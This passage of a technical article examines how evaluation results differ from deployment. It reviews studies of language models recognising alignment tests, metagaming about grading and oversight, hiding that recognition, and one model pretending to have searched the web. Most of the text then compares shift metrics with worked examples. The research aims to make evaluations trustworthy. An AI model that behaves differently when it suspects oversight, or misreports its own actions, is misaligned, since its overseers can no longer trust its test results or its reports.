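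To measure whether GPT-5.2 could tell a test from real use, Williams and colleagues had it write replies and then, in separate calls, classify the full transcripts. Other language-model monitors searched its reasoning for statements that it suspected an alignment test and for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight. The table compares real use and the simulation with tests of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals), tests of reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task as intended), and two capability benchmarks.

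| Transcripts | Classified as evaluation when asked | Stated suspicion | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

With one yes-or-no answer per transcript, the AUC is ½(1 + the share of test transcripts classified as evaluation − the share of real transcripts classified as evaluation). It is 0.50 for the simulation and about 0.97 for each of the traditional tests in the table. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies on both sides, so the two sides did not differ in model style. They could differ when a new model continues an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that regenerating even the last nine messages did not remove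 the effect of the original model's style.

The 0.97 appears to come largely from obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called `solution.py`. Suppose every evaluation task in the running example includes that request and no ticket in deployment A does. The AUC then rises to 1, from 0.65 based on task type alone. If the file name has no effect on the agent's work, the performance gap stays at +16 points. Removing the file name and repeating the test would show how much of the AUC depends on it.

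A low AUC can also be misleading, because the model can't detect a change in the success standard that leaves no trace in the transcript. In METR's study of merge decisions, the agents' transcripts were the same under both standards of success, so the AUC would be 0.5 despite the performance gap of about −24 points.

Williams and colleagues used the simulation to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in deployment. Stated suspicion was close to the forecast, at 2.2 cases per 100,000 replies against a predicted 2.7. But the forecast was far too low for cases where GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. These occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

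The simulation still predicted the direction of large changes well. Across three releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

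### Realism ratings

Agent sessions are harder to simulate because the result of a command depends on files and services outside the conversation. Developers of simulated sessions often measure progress by the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the simulated session as more realistic than the real one. If the judge ranks all sessions on one consistent scale, the win rate equals 1 minus the AUC.

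*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used Petri to run 50 sessions in which an agent faced a coding test it could not pass honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each with 25 real sessions from one author's use of Claude Code. When Petri could draw on real code, tool definitions and standing instructions, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, equivalent to a fall in AUC from about 0.95 to 0.67. Williams and colleagues achieved a larger improvement, from 11.6% to 49.5%, on OpenAI staff's coding sessions. However, they repeatedly adjusted the simulator's instructions to fool their judge, so a different judge might find cues that theirs missed, although they also strengthened the judge along the way.

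A low win rate may mean only that a task is unusual. Kissane and colleagues found that real conversations containing harmful requests won fewer comparisons than ordinary real ones. An evaluator who compares a high-stakes test with everyday coding sessions will therefore get a low win rate even if the simulation is excellent.

The order in which a pair of transcripts is shown also affects the judge's choice. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that Sonnet 4.5 chose simulated sessions 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Even after Menon balanced the order, Sonnet 4.5 gave the simulations win rates of 28% to 45%, which imply an AUC between 0.55 and 0.72. Yet its separate ratings from 0 to 10 ranked every simulation below every real transcript, which implies an AUC of 1. Menon used only ten transcripts from each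 setting, so these numbers are rough, but they are a good reason to show every pair in both orders and to report separate ratings as well.

Separate ratings can be poorly calibrated. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the transcripts it calls tests with 90% confidence are tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. A poorly calibrated judge can still have a high AUC, because the AUC depends only on how the judge ranks the transcripts. Calibration matters when an evaluator wants to know how often a model mistakes real use for a test.

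### Recognition without stated suspicion

When asked, GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-bench transcript as an evaluation, but it never stated a suspicion of an alignment test in its reasoning during the tasks. The monitor checking that reasoning was looking for alignment tests, so it is unsurprising that it found no such suspicion on a coding benchmark. Souly and colleagues offer a better comparison because they measured both recognition and stated suspicion on sabotage scenarios. With reasoning enabled, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the scenarios as tests. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not see its reasoning.

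thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Opus 4.6 stated suspicion less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognise tests without saying so. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that stated suspicion was significantly higher than in earlier models. A change in stated suspicion between releases is therefore weak evidence of a change in recognition.

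Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for signs that it recognizes a test without asking it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed the average difference in activations between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator, then scored other prompts by how far they lay in that direction. At the best layer of each model, these scores separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. But on 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, the scores had a correlation of less than 0.19 with suspicion stated in the models' answers. All 1,000 questions were tests and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no suspicion, so there was little variation to correlate. Even so, the correlation is too low for stated suspicion to replace these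 scores on individual prompts.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in deployment. To find out whether recognition affects what the model does, an evaluator has to change the cues that suggest a test, or the model's internal state, while keeping the task the same, and then compare the model's behaviour.

Kissane and colleagues' comparison comes close to this. The more realistic sessions did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tests. But the judge picked out the simulation in about two-thirds of comparisons, so the agent may have recognised many of the more realistic sessions too. Li and colleagues cite several studies with stronger designs, in which researchers altered internal activations linked to awareness and found changes in safety-related behaviour. Heidari and colleagues increased stated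 suspicion with a similar method, but a change in what a model says about testing is not evidence that it acts differently on the task.

Reasoning transcripts offer indirect evidence. In Williams and colleagues' data, a monitor model rated how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings depend on how the monitor interpreted the reasoning, and nobody reran the same tasks without the metagaming. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an unreviewed study of 32,000 responses from six models, found that a prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals better than stated awareness did. Framing can also affect how a model interprets a request, so this doesn't establish that recognizing a test caused the changes.

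OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, while Anthropic describes the effects for Sonnet 5 as modest so far. Both may be right, since the effect can vary between models and tests.

A recent dispute about GPT-6 Astra shows that a good result is hard to interpret without a controlled comparison. OpenAI tested whether Astra would use a forbidden shortcut planted near a difficult task. Astra never tried to, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in most runs. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs and probably recognised the test. Astra also left the shortcut alone in the runs without such reasoning, which is some evidence against the idea that recognising the test explains the result, though Astra could have recognised it without saying so. OpenAI's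 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model that didn't fail in these tests may still be unreliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

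## Recognising different shifts that receive the same score

In deployment A, the agent does better than in the evaluation because users have more short, tidy tasks and fewer long, messy ones. A manager can't learn this from the distance score alone, as three more invented workplaces show.

Deployment B swaps those two shares, so 45% of its tasks are long and messy. Deployment C has the same shares of short, tidy tasks and long, messy tasks as the evaluation, but 45% of its tasks are short and messy and only 5% are long and tidy. The agent's success rate on each type of task is the same in A, B and C as in the evaluation. Deployment D has the same mix of tasks as the evaluation, but the company uses stricter automated tests, which halve the success rate on every type.

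| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tidy | 45% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Short, messy | 25% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| Long, tidy | 25% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Long, messy | 5% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| Average success | 68.5% | 36.5% | 54.5% | 26.25% |
| Performance gap (points) | +16 | −16 | +2 | −26.25 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| KL(Q‖P), nats | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon, nats | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0 |
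| PSI | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1 (types at 1 to 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MMD (σ = 1) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Change in average messiness | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

Total variation, KL, Jensen-Shannon and the PSI give A, B and C the same score. Each formula compares every type's share in deployment with its share in the evaluation and adds up the results. In all three deployments, one share rises from 25% to 45%, one falls from 25% to 5%, and two stay the same. The deployments differ only in which types' shares change, and that doesn't affect the score. *When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry* (2022) points out more generally that divergences like KL don't change when someone relabels the outcomes. Tipton's index, the effective sample size and the best possible classifier accuracy also give the three deployments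 equal scores, for the same reason.

There are 12 ways to move 20 percentage points from one type to another. All 12 have the same scores on these measures, but their performance gaps are ±2, ±6, ±8, ±8, ±10 and ±16 points.

### Direction and the distance between tasks

None of the distances in the table distinguishes A from B, because each formula squares the differences, takes their absolute values or treats the types alike. KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, but not on difficulty, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.184 for both deployments.

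Developers of image generators have a similar problem. Their usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the Fréchet distance between embeddings of real and generated images. A generator's images can be too varied or too alike. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) points out that FID can't distinguish these two faults because it stays the same when the two samples swap places. Chen therefore adds a separate signed value that compares how similar the images are to one another within each sample. An evaluator could use the same idea to check whether deployment tasks are more varied than test tasks, but more varied tasks aren't necessarily harder.

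The change in the average checklist total for messiness has a sign, and it separates A from B. But it is +0.8 for both B and C, because 70% of tasks are messy in both. In C, the extra messiness lowers success by 7 points, but the larger share of short tasks raises it by 9, so success rises by 2 points overall. The positive sign correctly shows that the tasks are messier, but an evaluator who expected lower success in C would be wrong.

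Wasserstein-1 gives C a different score from A and B, but only because of how the example numbers the types. Positions 1 to 4 happen to run from the highest success rate to the lowest, and C's change is between neighbouring positions. On the alternative scale described earlier, which counts changes in length and tidiness as separate steps, A, B and C all score 0.4. If distance is measured in hours of work, all three score 1.4.

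The most useful scale for predicting success places each type at its success rate. On this scale, Wasserstein-1 is 16 points for A and B and 2 points for C, which equals the size of the gap in each case. The distance can exceed the gap when some tasks become harder and others easier, because it adds up these movements while their effects on average success partly cancel. Under covariate shift, an evaluator who knows the success rates can compute the gap directly and doesn't need this distance.

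### Differences within categories and beyond the first two moments

Sorting tasks into categories hides differences within each category. Suppose half of the long, tidy tasks in the evaluation take 4 hours and half take 12, and the agent succeeds at 80% of the 4-hour tasks and 20% of the 12-hour tasks. The success rate for the category is 50%, as in the running example. If a workplace has deployment A's mix but all its long, tidy tasks take 12 hours, average success is 61% instead of 68.5%, yet every score based on the four types is unchanged.

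The choice of categories can also change which kind of shift seems to have occurred. Suppose only the mix of 4-hour and 12-hour tasks differs between evaluation and deployment. This is covariate shift if the two lengths have separate categories. But if both are in a single "long, tidy" category, the success rate in that category falls from 50% to 20%, which looks like conditional shift. An evaluator who finds a lower success rate within a category should therefore check whether the tasks in it have changed before concluding that the standard of success has changed.

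The Fréchet distance doesn't need categories, but it uses only the mean and covariance of the data. In the evaluation, half of the tasks have a messiness score of 2 and half have a score of 6, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. A deployment could have 75% of tasks scoring 4, 12.5% scoring 0 and 12.5% scoring 8. The mean and standard deviation would be the same, so the Fréchet distance between the messiness scores would be zero, although the two settings have no scores in common. If an agent completed every task that scored 5 or less and failed the rest, its success rate would be 50% in the evaluation and 87.5% in deployment.

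Chen proves that every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance shares its mean and covariance with another distribution. *MIND* (2026), which proposes an alternative to FID, describes how to build one. The method places two points on opposite sides of the mean along each principal direction of the data, then weights each pair to reproduce the variance in that direction. For embeddings with 512 dimensions, a dataset that repeats at most 1,024 distinct points would have a Fréchet distance of zero from the entire original dataset.

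Chen also tested this by starting from noise and adjusting 512 images until the mean and covariance of their embeddings matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference. A lower FID should mean a closer match. The real photographs scored high mainly because the sample was small, an effect the optimised noise avoided.

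A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Chen compared real image embeddings with artificial ones that fell into two clusters but had the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 examples on each side, FID was 24.5 for the artificial data and 24.3 for a second sample of real data. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. A version of MMD that developers often use for images has a similar weakness, because its kernel compares only moments up to the third. The Gaussian kernel used for the running example can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but may still miss one in a finite sample.

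### Dependence between features

Many monitoring systems compute a PSI for each feature separately. Suppose 45% of a workplace's tasks are short and tidy, 5% are short and messy, 5% are long and tidy, and 45% are long and messy. Half of the tasks are short and half are messy, as in the evaluation, so the PSI is zero for both length and tidiness. But long tasks are now usually messy, and total variation across the four types is 0.40.

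*Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a mathematical example of the same problem, in which tests of single features miss a change in the relationship between them. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues tested methods for detecting shifts at the online retailer Trendyol. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), they warn that tests of single features can't detect changes in correlation, and they recommend comparing all the columns together.

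A change in correlation may not affect performance much. Average success in this workplace is 50.5%, only 2 points below the evaluation average, because messiness lowers success by a similar amount on short tasks (30 points) and long ones (40 points). A different agent might handle either difficulty alone but not both together. If it succeeded at 10% of long, messy tasks and 90% of all others, its average would fall from 70% in the evaluation to 54% in this workplace. Evaluators therefore have most reason to compare features jointly when difficulties cause more failures together than their separate effects would suggest.

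Combining per-feature results can also produce false alarms. One method that Pullu and colleagues tested uses the largest difference in any column. Some columns contained identifiers, which differed greatly between the reference sample and later data because of how the team had drawn the samples. The method therefore raised an alarm every time, whether or not the team had added a shift. Including ticket numbers among the features for a coding agent would be the same mistake. New tickets always have new numbers, so the maximum would stay high even if the work hadn't changed.

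### When the standard of success changes

Deployment D has the lowest success rate of the four, but every distance in the table is zero for it. The distances compare tasks, and D has the same tasks as the evaluation, so more task data or a better embedding wouldn't reveal the difference. Evaluators need outcomes from deployment to find it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) leaves this kind of change, called conditional shift, out of its scope because studying it requires labelled data from both settings.

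Pullu and colleagues compare an outcome column as well as the features. The outcome can be a label that the model produces, but such a label wouldn't help in deployment D if the agent reported success by the old standard. An evaluator with results from the company's own tests would find that the share of successes had fallen from 52.5% to 26.25%, and would then already know the performance gap.

Even when the inputs do change, the change may be compatible with very different results. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can determine a model's accuracy in a new setting from labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data without assumptions strong enough to fix the chance of each outcome given each input. In one of the paper's examples, the same set of inputs could result from either covariate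 shift or label shift, with a different error rate in each case.

The agent that sorts bug reports can show how different shifts receive the same score. In the test, half of the reports describe real defects and half are false alarms. 90% of the real defects and 40% of the false alarms come with a crash log. The agent labels reports with a log as real defects and the rest as false alarms, so it is right 75% of the time. In deployment, the evaluator sees only that the share of reports with logs has fallen from 65% to 45%.

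Under label shift, the share of reports with logs fell because real defects became rarer. If 10% of reports are real, 45% have logs (0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 40%), as observed, and the agent's accuracy is 63% (0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 60%).

Under covariate shift, the chance that a report is real stays the same as in the test, both for reports with logs and for those without. The agent correctly judged 69% of reports with logs and 86% of those without, so its accuracy in deployment is about 0.45 × 69% + 0.55 × 86% ≈ 78%.

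The same logs are thus consistent with either a loss of 12 points or a gain of 3. The evaluator could grade a random sample of deployment reports to find out which is correct. About 10% would describe real defects in the first case and 39% in the second, so 50 reports would probably be enough.

### Profiles behind one checklist total

METR's messiness score adds up a labeller's answers to 16 yes-or-no questions, so 65,536 possible feature profiles share only 17 scores. A score of 3 can come from 560 different profiles, and a score of 8 from 12,870. Two profiles that score 3 may have no features in common, and two that score 8 may differ on all 16.

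Two tasks can both total 3 for different reasons. In one, the agent has to find a password with a limited number of guesses, which adds the same three points as the guess counter described earlier. In the other, the agent summarises a customer's complaint, which adds three points because the task comes from real life, a person has to grade it, and the agent can't check its answer along the way. A company could reduce failures on the summary by having someone review each draft, but a review at the end wouldn't help with the password because the agent would already have used up its guesses.

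Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks like the summary and 30% of tasks like the password. If the evaluation contains only the first kind and deployment contains only the second, the checklist gives a shift score of zero, but the success rate falls by 40 percentage points.

Averaging over tasks hides further differences. A workplace where every task has three features has the same average as one where half the tasks have none and half have six. An agent that could handle up to four features at once would succeed at every task in the first workplace but fail half the tasks in the second. Weighting the features differently would give different scores to some profiles that tie, but it wouldn't restore the information lost in the average. An evaluator can reduce this loss by reporting how many tasks have each number of features and how often each feature occurs.

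### How far a score limits the outcome

A score may limit the size of the performance gap even if it doesn't determine the gap exactly. Under covariate shift, the gap is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · sᵢ, as in the first section. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences qᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every success rate therefore leaves the gap unchanged.

Choose the constant halfway between the highest and lowest success rates, which is 50% in the running example. Every success rate then lies within R/2 of that constant, where R is the range from lowest to highest. The gap can't be larger than R/2 multiplied by Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|, and that sum is twice the total variation. This gives the limit introduced earlier with total variation:

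|performance gap| ≤ total variation × R.

The limit is 16 points for A, B and C. A and B both reach it, but in opposite directions. In C, the change is between types whose success rates differ by only 10 points, so the gap is 2 points.

If an evaluator knows only that total variation is 0.20, average success could therefore be anywhere from 36.5% to 68.5%. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates for other values of total variation.

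| Total variation | Limit on the gap | Lowest success | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 points | 48.5% | 56.5% |
| 0.20 | 16 points | 36.5% | 68.5% |
| 0.40 | 32 points | 25% | 78.5% |
| 0.75 | 60 points | 10% | 90% |

At 0.40 and above, the true range is narrower than the limit allows, because only 25% of the evaluation's tasks are long and messy. Once those have been replaced, further improvement has to come from replacing easier tasks.

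A manager can sometimes make a decision even with a range this wide. If they would adopt the agent at any success rate above 35%, a total variation of 0.20 is low enough, provided that the success rate on each type stays the same in deployment. If they need 50%, A and C qualify but B doesn't, and the manager can't distinguish them by score. The evaluator also needs the success rates by type, because with only the overall average, R could be as large as 100 points, and the limit would be 20 points instead of 16.

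KL divergence gives a different limit on the gap. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.184 nats allows a total variation of up to 0.30 and a gap of up to 24 points. Equal PSI values don't guarantee equal limits on the gap either. A deployment with shares of 51%, 24%, 18% and 7% has the same PSI as A, 0.44, but a gap of +17.5 points.

Total variation belongs to a family that statisticians call integral probability metrics. To compute one, they choose a set of functions that assign a number to every task, and find the function whose average differs most between P and Q. The score is that difference:

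d(P, Q) = max over f in F of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|.

For total variation, F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. For Wasserstein-1, it contains functions that change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between tasks. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) describes Wasserstein-1 this way and credits Müller with the general family. For MMD, the kernel determines F.

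An agent's success rate also assigns a number to every task, so if it belongs to F, perhaps after rescaling, the distance limits the performance gap. With the four types at positions 1 to 4, success rates differ by at most 40 points between neighbouring types, so Wasserstein-1 limits the gap to 0.6 × 40 = 24 points for A and B and 0.2 × 40 = 8 points for C. Total variation gives a tighter limit for A and B but a looser one for C. Both limits are valid, so an evaluator can use the smaller.

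These limits all assume that the success rate on each type stays the same. If a stricter standard could cut every success rate by up to half, the range for a total variation of 0.20 would widen to between 18.25% and 68.5%. Without any assumption about the standard, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, whatever the score.

### A limit that allows for changed labels

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) derives a limit on a model's error rate that allows both the inputs and the correct answers to change. The theory applies to models that give yes-or-no answers, such as the agent that sorts bug reports. We can write the error rate of such a classifier h as ε_P(h) in the evaluation and ε_Q(h) in deployment.

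In Ben-David and colleagues' first theorem, the error in deployment is at most the sum of the error in the evaluation, twice the total variation, and the average difference between the correct answers in the two settings. They saw two problems with using total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and it includes differences that would never affect the classifiers in question.

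Their second theorem uses a narrower distance. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, for example all those that add up weighted word counts. Any two of them will disagree about some share of the inputs. The distance is twice the largest change in that share between the evaluation and deployment, for any pair of classifiers in H. Ben-David and colleagues call this the HΔH-divergence, and it requires no labels. The result is

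ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ, called here the joint classifier. In deployment, h can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two rates. By the definition of the distance, they disagree at most ½d more often in deployment than in the evaluation. In the evaluation, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its evaluation error, plus ½d, plus the joint classifier's errors in the two settings, which sum to λ.

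A large λ means no single classifier in H works well in both settings. Suppose that 30% of bug reports in both settings are complaints about slow performance. The people who labelled the test called these false alarms, but the company considers them real defects. A classifier that reads only the report must be wrong about each complaint in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. The distance is zero because the reports look the same in both settings. A classifier that made no errors in the test would be wrong about 30% of reports in deployment, which is the most the limit allows if λ is 0.30.

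No one can work out this value of λ from the reports alone, because the reports would be the same if the company agreed with the test's labellers, in which case λ could be zero. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ takes labels from the new setting, and that someone with enough of those labels wouldn't need to adapt a classifier from the old setting.

Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by training a model to represent both settings in the same way, which makes the measured distance small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample with conditional shift in which matching representations and low error in the original setting weren't enough for success in the new one. An evaluator who edits a benchmark until its distance from deployment is small takes the same risk.

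Reweighting also requires assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but where training on reweighted data greatly improves the model in one and makes it much worse in the other.

### When one number is enough

One number is enough when all the deployments being considered differ from the evaluation along the same known path. Suppose a company knows that its workload can change only by replacing long, messy tasks with short, tidy ones. If the replaced share is m, total variation is m and average success is 52.5 + 80m, for any m up to 0.25, so the company can calculate its expected success from the distance alone.

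The formula has to match the path the shift takes. Along the path from the evaluation to C, where short, messy tasks replace long, tidy ones, success rises by only 10m. An evaluator who applied the first formula to C would predict 68.5% success instead of 54.5%. If evaluators don't know in advance which tasks will replace which, they need at least a second number.

Ben-David and colleagues found a case where the shifts come close to following a single path. They trained models to tell positive from negative reviews of products such as books and kitchen equipment, then applied them to clothing reviews. Models trained on more distant product types made more errors. λ was small enough to ignore, probably because praise and complaints use many of the same words for every product. Even so, the distance was useful only for ranking. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above 0.5, so the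 formula allowed error rates worse than random guessing.

Distances can also track the severity of a deliberately introduced shift. Chen proposes a score that rose with severity within every type of change tested, including some where FID stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Pullu and colleagues added four types of shift to 137.5 million rows of Trendyol's data. For strong shifts, scores from their best method, a form of MMD, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the size of the added shift. The method could not reliably distinguish shifted from unshifted data when they altered the outcome in fewer than 0.6% of rows. Both studies compared scores with the size of a known change, which is weaker evidence than comparing them with a model's success.

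Researchers have also fitted lines that predict accuracy from a distance, using deployments where they have labels. Garg and colleagues object that the relationship can vary substantially with the kind of shift. An evaluator would therefore need to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing suitable deployments for fitting the line.

A single number can also be enough if it is meant to predict the outcome. Under covariate shift, one such number is the average of the evaluation's success rates, reweighted by deployment shares, which is 68.5%, 36.5% and 54.5% for A, B and C. Unlike a distance, this average depends on the agent. A second agent might succeed at 70% of short tasks and 40% of long ones regardless of tidiness. Its performance gap would be +6 points in A, −6 in B and +6 in C, so A and C would be equally favourable for it.

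Garg and colleagues predict a model's accuracy in deployment from its confidence in its answers. If the model answers 75% of test examples correctly, they find the confidence level that 75% of the test examples exceed. The predicted accuracy is the share of new examples that exceed the same level. Across several image and text benchmarks, these predictions were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

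*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* uses a simpler indicator, the model's confidence, measured as the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 50% and scaled from 0 to 1. The indicator fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model became much worse, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other, where performance improved slightly. It moved in the same direction as performance at both hospitals, but it changed less where performance changed more. Two hospitals are too few to show how often the direction would match elsewhere.

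Predicting success rates from a model's confidence works only if that confidence falls when the model's answers get worse. In deployment D, the agent receives the same tasks and produces the same work as in the evaluation, so its confidence is also the same. Garg and colleagues' method would therefore predict a success rate of 52.5%, twice the true value.

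## Testing whether the score predicts the change in performance

An evaluator can test whether a shift score predicts performance by comparing it with measured success in several deployments. This takes more work than computing the score, because someone has to grade the system's output in each deployment. Without those grades, the evaluator can't tell whether a high score means worse performance.

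### The procedure

1. Collect several shifts with known outcomes. For a coding agent, each shift could be one team whose maintainers have graded a random sample of the agent's work. With 50 graded tickets per team, each success rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so small differences between teams mean little.
2. Compute the score for each shift with the same categories, embedding model and settings, preferably before looking at the outcomes.
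3. Compute the performance gap for each shift and keep its sign.
4. Check whether shifts with higher scores also have larger losses of performance.
5. Fit a line to some of the shifts and use it to predict the gap in the others. Compare the average error with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the gap is always zero.
6. Count the independent shifts, and repeat the analysis without each one in turn.

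The usual measure for step 4 is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the losses. ρ is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A score that works as a warning should have a clearly positive ρ.

The four invented deployments show why steps 5 and 6 are necessary. A, B and C all have a total variation of 0.20, and D has 0. The performance gaps for A to D are +16, −16, +2 and −26.25 points, so ρ between the score and the loss is −0.77. Despite its size, this correlation is weak evidence that higher scores go with smaller losses. It comes entirely from D, and a correlation this strong in either direction would occur half the time if the scores and losses were unrelated (p = 0.5).

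The score also predicts the gap poorly. A line fitted to the other three deployments predicts a gap of −7 points for A, +9 for B and 0 for C, with an average error of 16.7 points. Assuming no gap for these three gives an average error of only 11.3 points. No line can be fitted for D because the other three deployments have identical scores.

With four shifts, even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.08. With nine, ρ has to reach about 0.70 for p to fall below 0.05, and with 20, about 0.45. The shifts also need to differ in kind. METR's slope for messiness, for example, came from tasks within one test suite, so we can't tell from it how well messiness predicts gaps between workplaces.

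### Nine traffic shifts

*Severe but Harmless* carries out most of these steps for models that forecast road traffic. It uses three datasets that together have 1,248 sensors and about 49 million readings. METR-LA (unrelated to the evaluator METR) and PEMS-BAY record vehicle speeds, and LargeST-SD records vehicle counts. The researchers made three shifts from each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a group in another location.

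The test used two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without retraining them. Each model predicted the next 12 readings from the previous 512. The outcome was the percentage change in the average absolute error, so a positive number means the forecasts got worse. The main severity measure was the Wasserstein-1 distance between the readings in the two conditions. Its values are comparable only within a dataset, because the units differ between datasets.

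| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
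| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The shift with the largest distance in every dataset was to off-peak hours, and both models performed better there. In LargeST-SD, only the shift with the smallest distance, to weekends, made them perform worse. An operator who investigated that dataset's shifts in order, starting with the largest distance, would have reached the harmful one last.

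To combine the datasets, the researchers divided each distance by the largest one in its dataset and averaged the two models' results. Across the nine settings, the Spearman correlation between severity and the change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Correlations were similar for two other severity measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (−0.25, p = 0.51) and the difference in means (−0.41, p = 0.28). Counting each model separately gives 18 results and a correlation of −0.51 for Wasserstein-1, but both models were tested on the same shifts, so the results aren't independent.

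A p-value of 0.20 is too high to conclude that more severe shifts do less harm. If the nine settings were independent, a rough 95% interval for the true correlation would run from −0.9 to +0.3. That range still counts against the strong positive correlation an operator would want from a warning score.

The correlation is also negative only because of one kind of shift, to off-peak traffic, which is easier to forecast. Without the three off-peak settings, the published values for the other six give a correlation of +0.14. With or without those three settings, severity has no clear relationship with harm.

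The individual results are uncertain too. For LargeST-SD weekends, the 95% interval for the increase in error is 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 but −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so TimesFM's error may not have increased. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. Grouping the sensors differently changes the result for other sensors in LargeST-SD from an improvement to a decline in performance.

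### Why the distance can grow while the error stays the same

Chronos-2 and TimesFM standardise their inputs. In the simplest version, the model subtracts the mean m of the recent readings and divides by their standard deviation s. A neural network g makes a forecast from the result, and the model then converts the forecast back to the original units:

f(x) = s · g((x − m) / s) + m.

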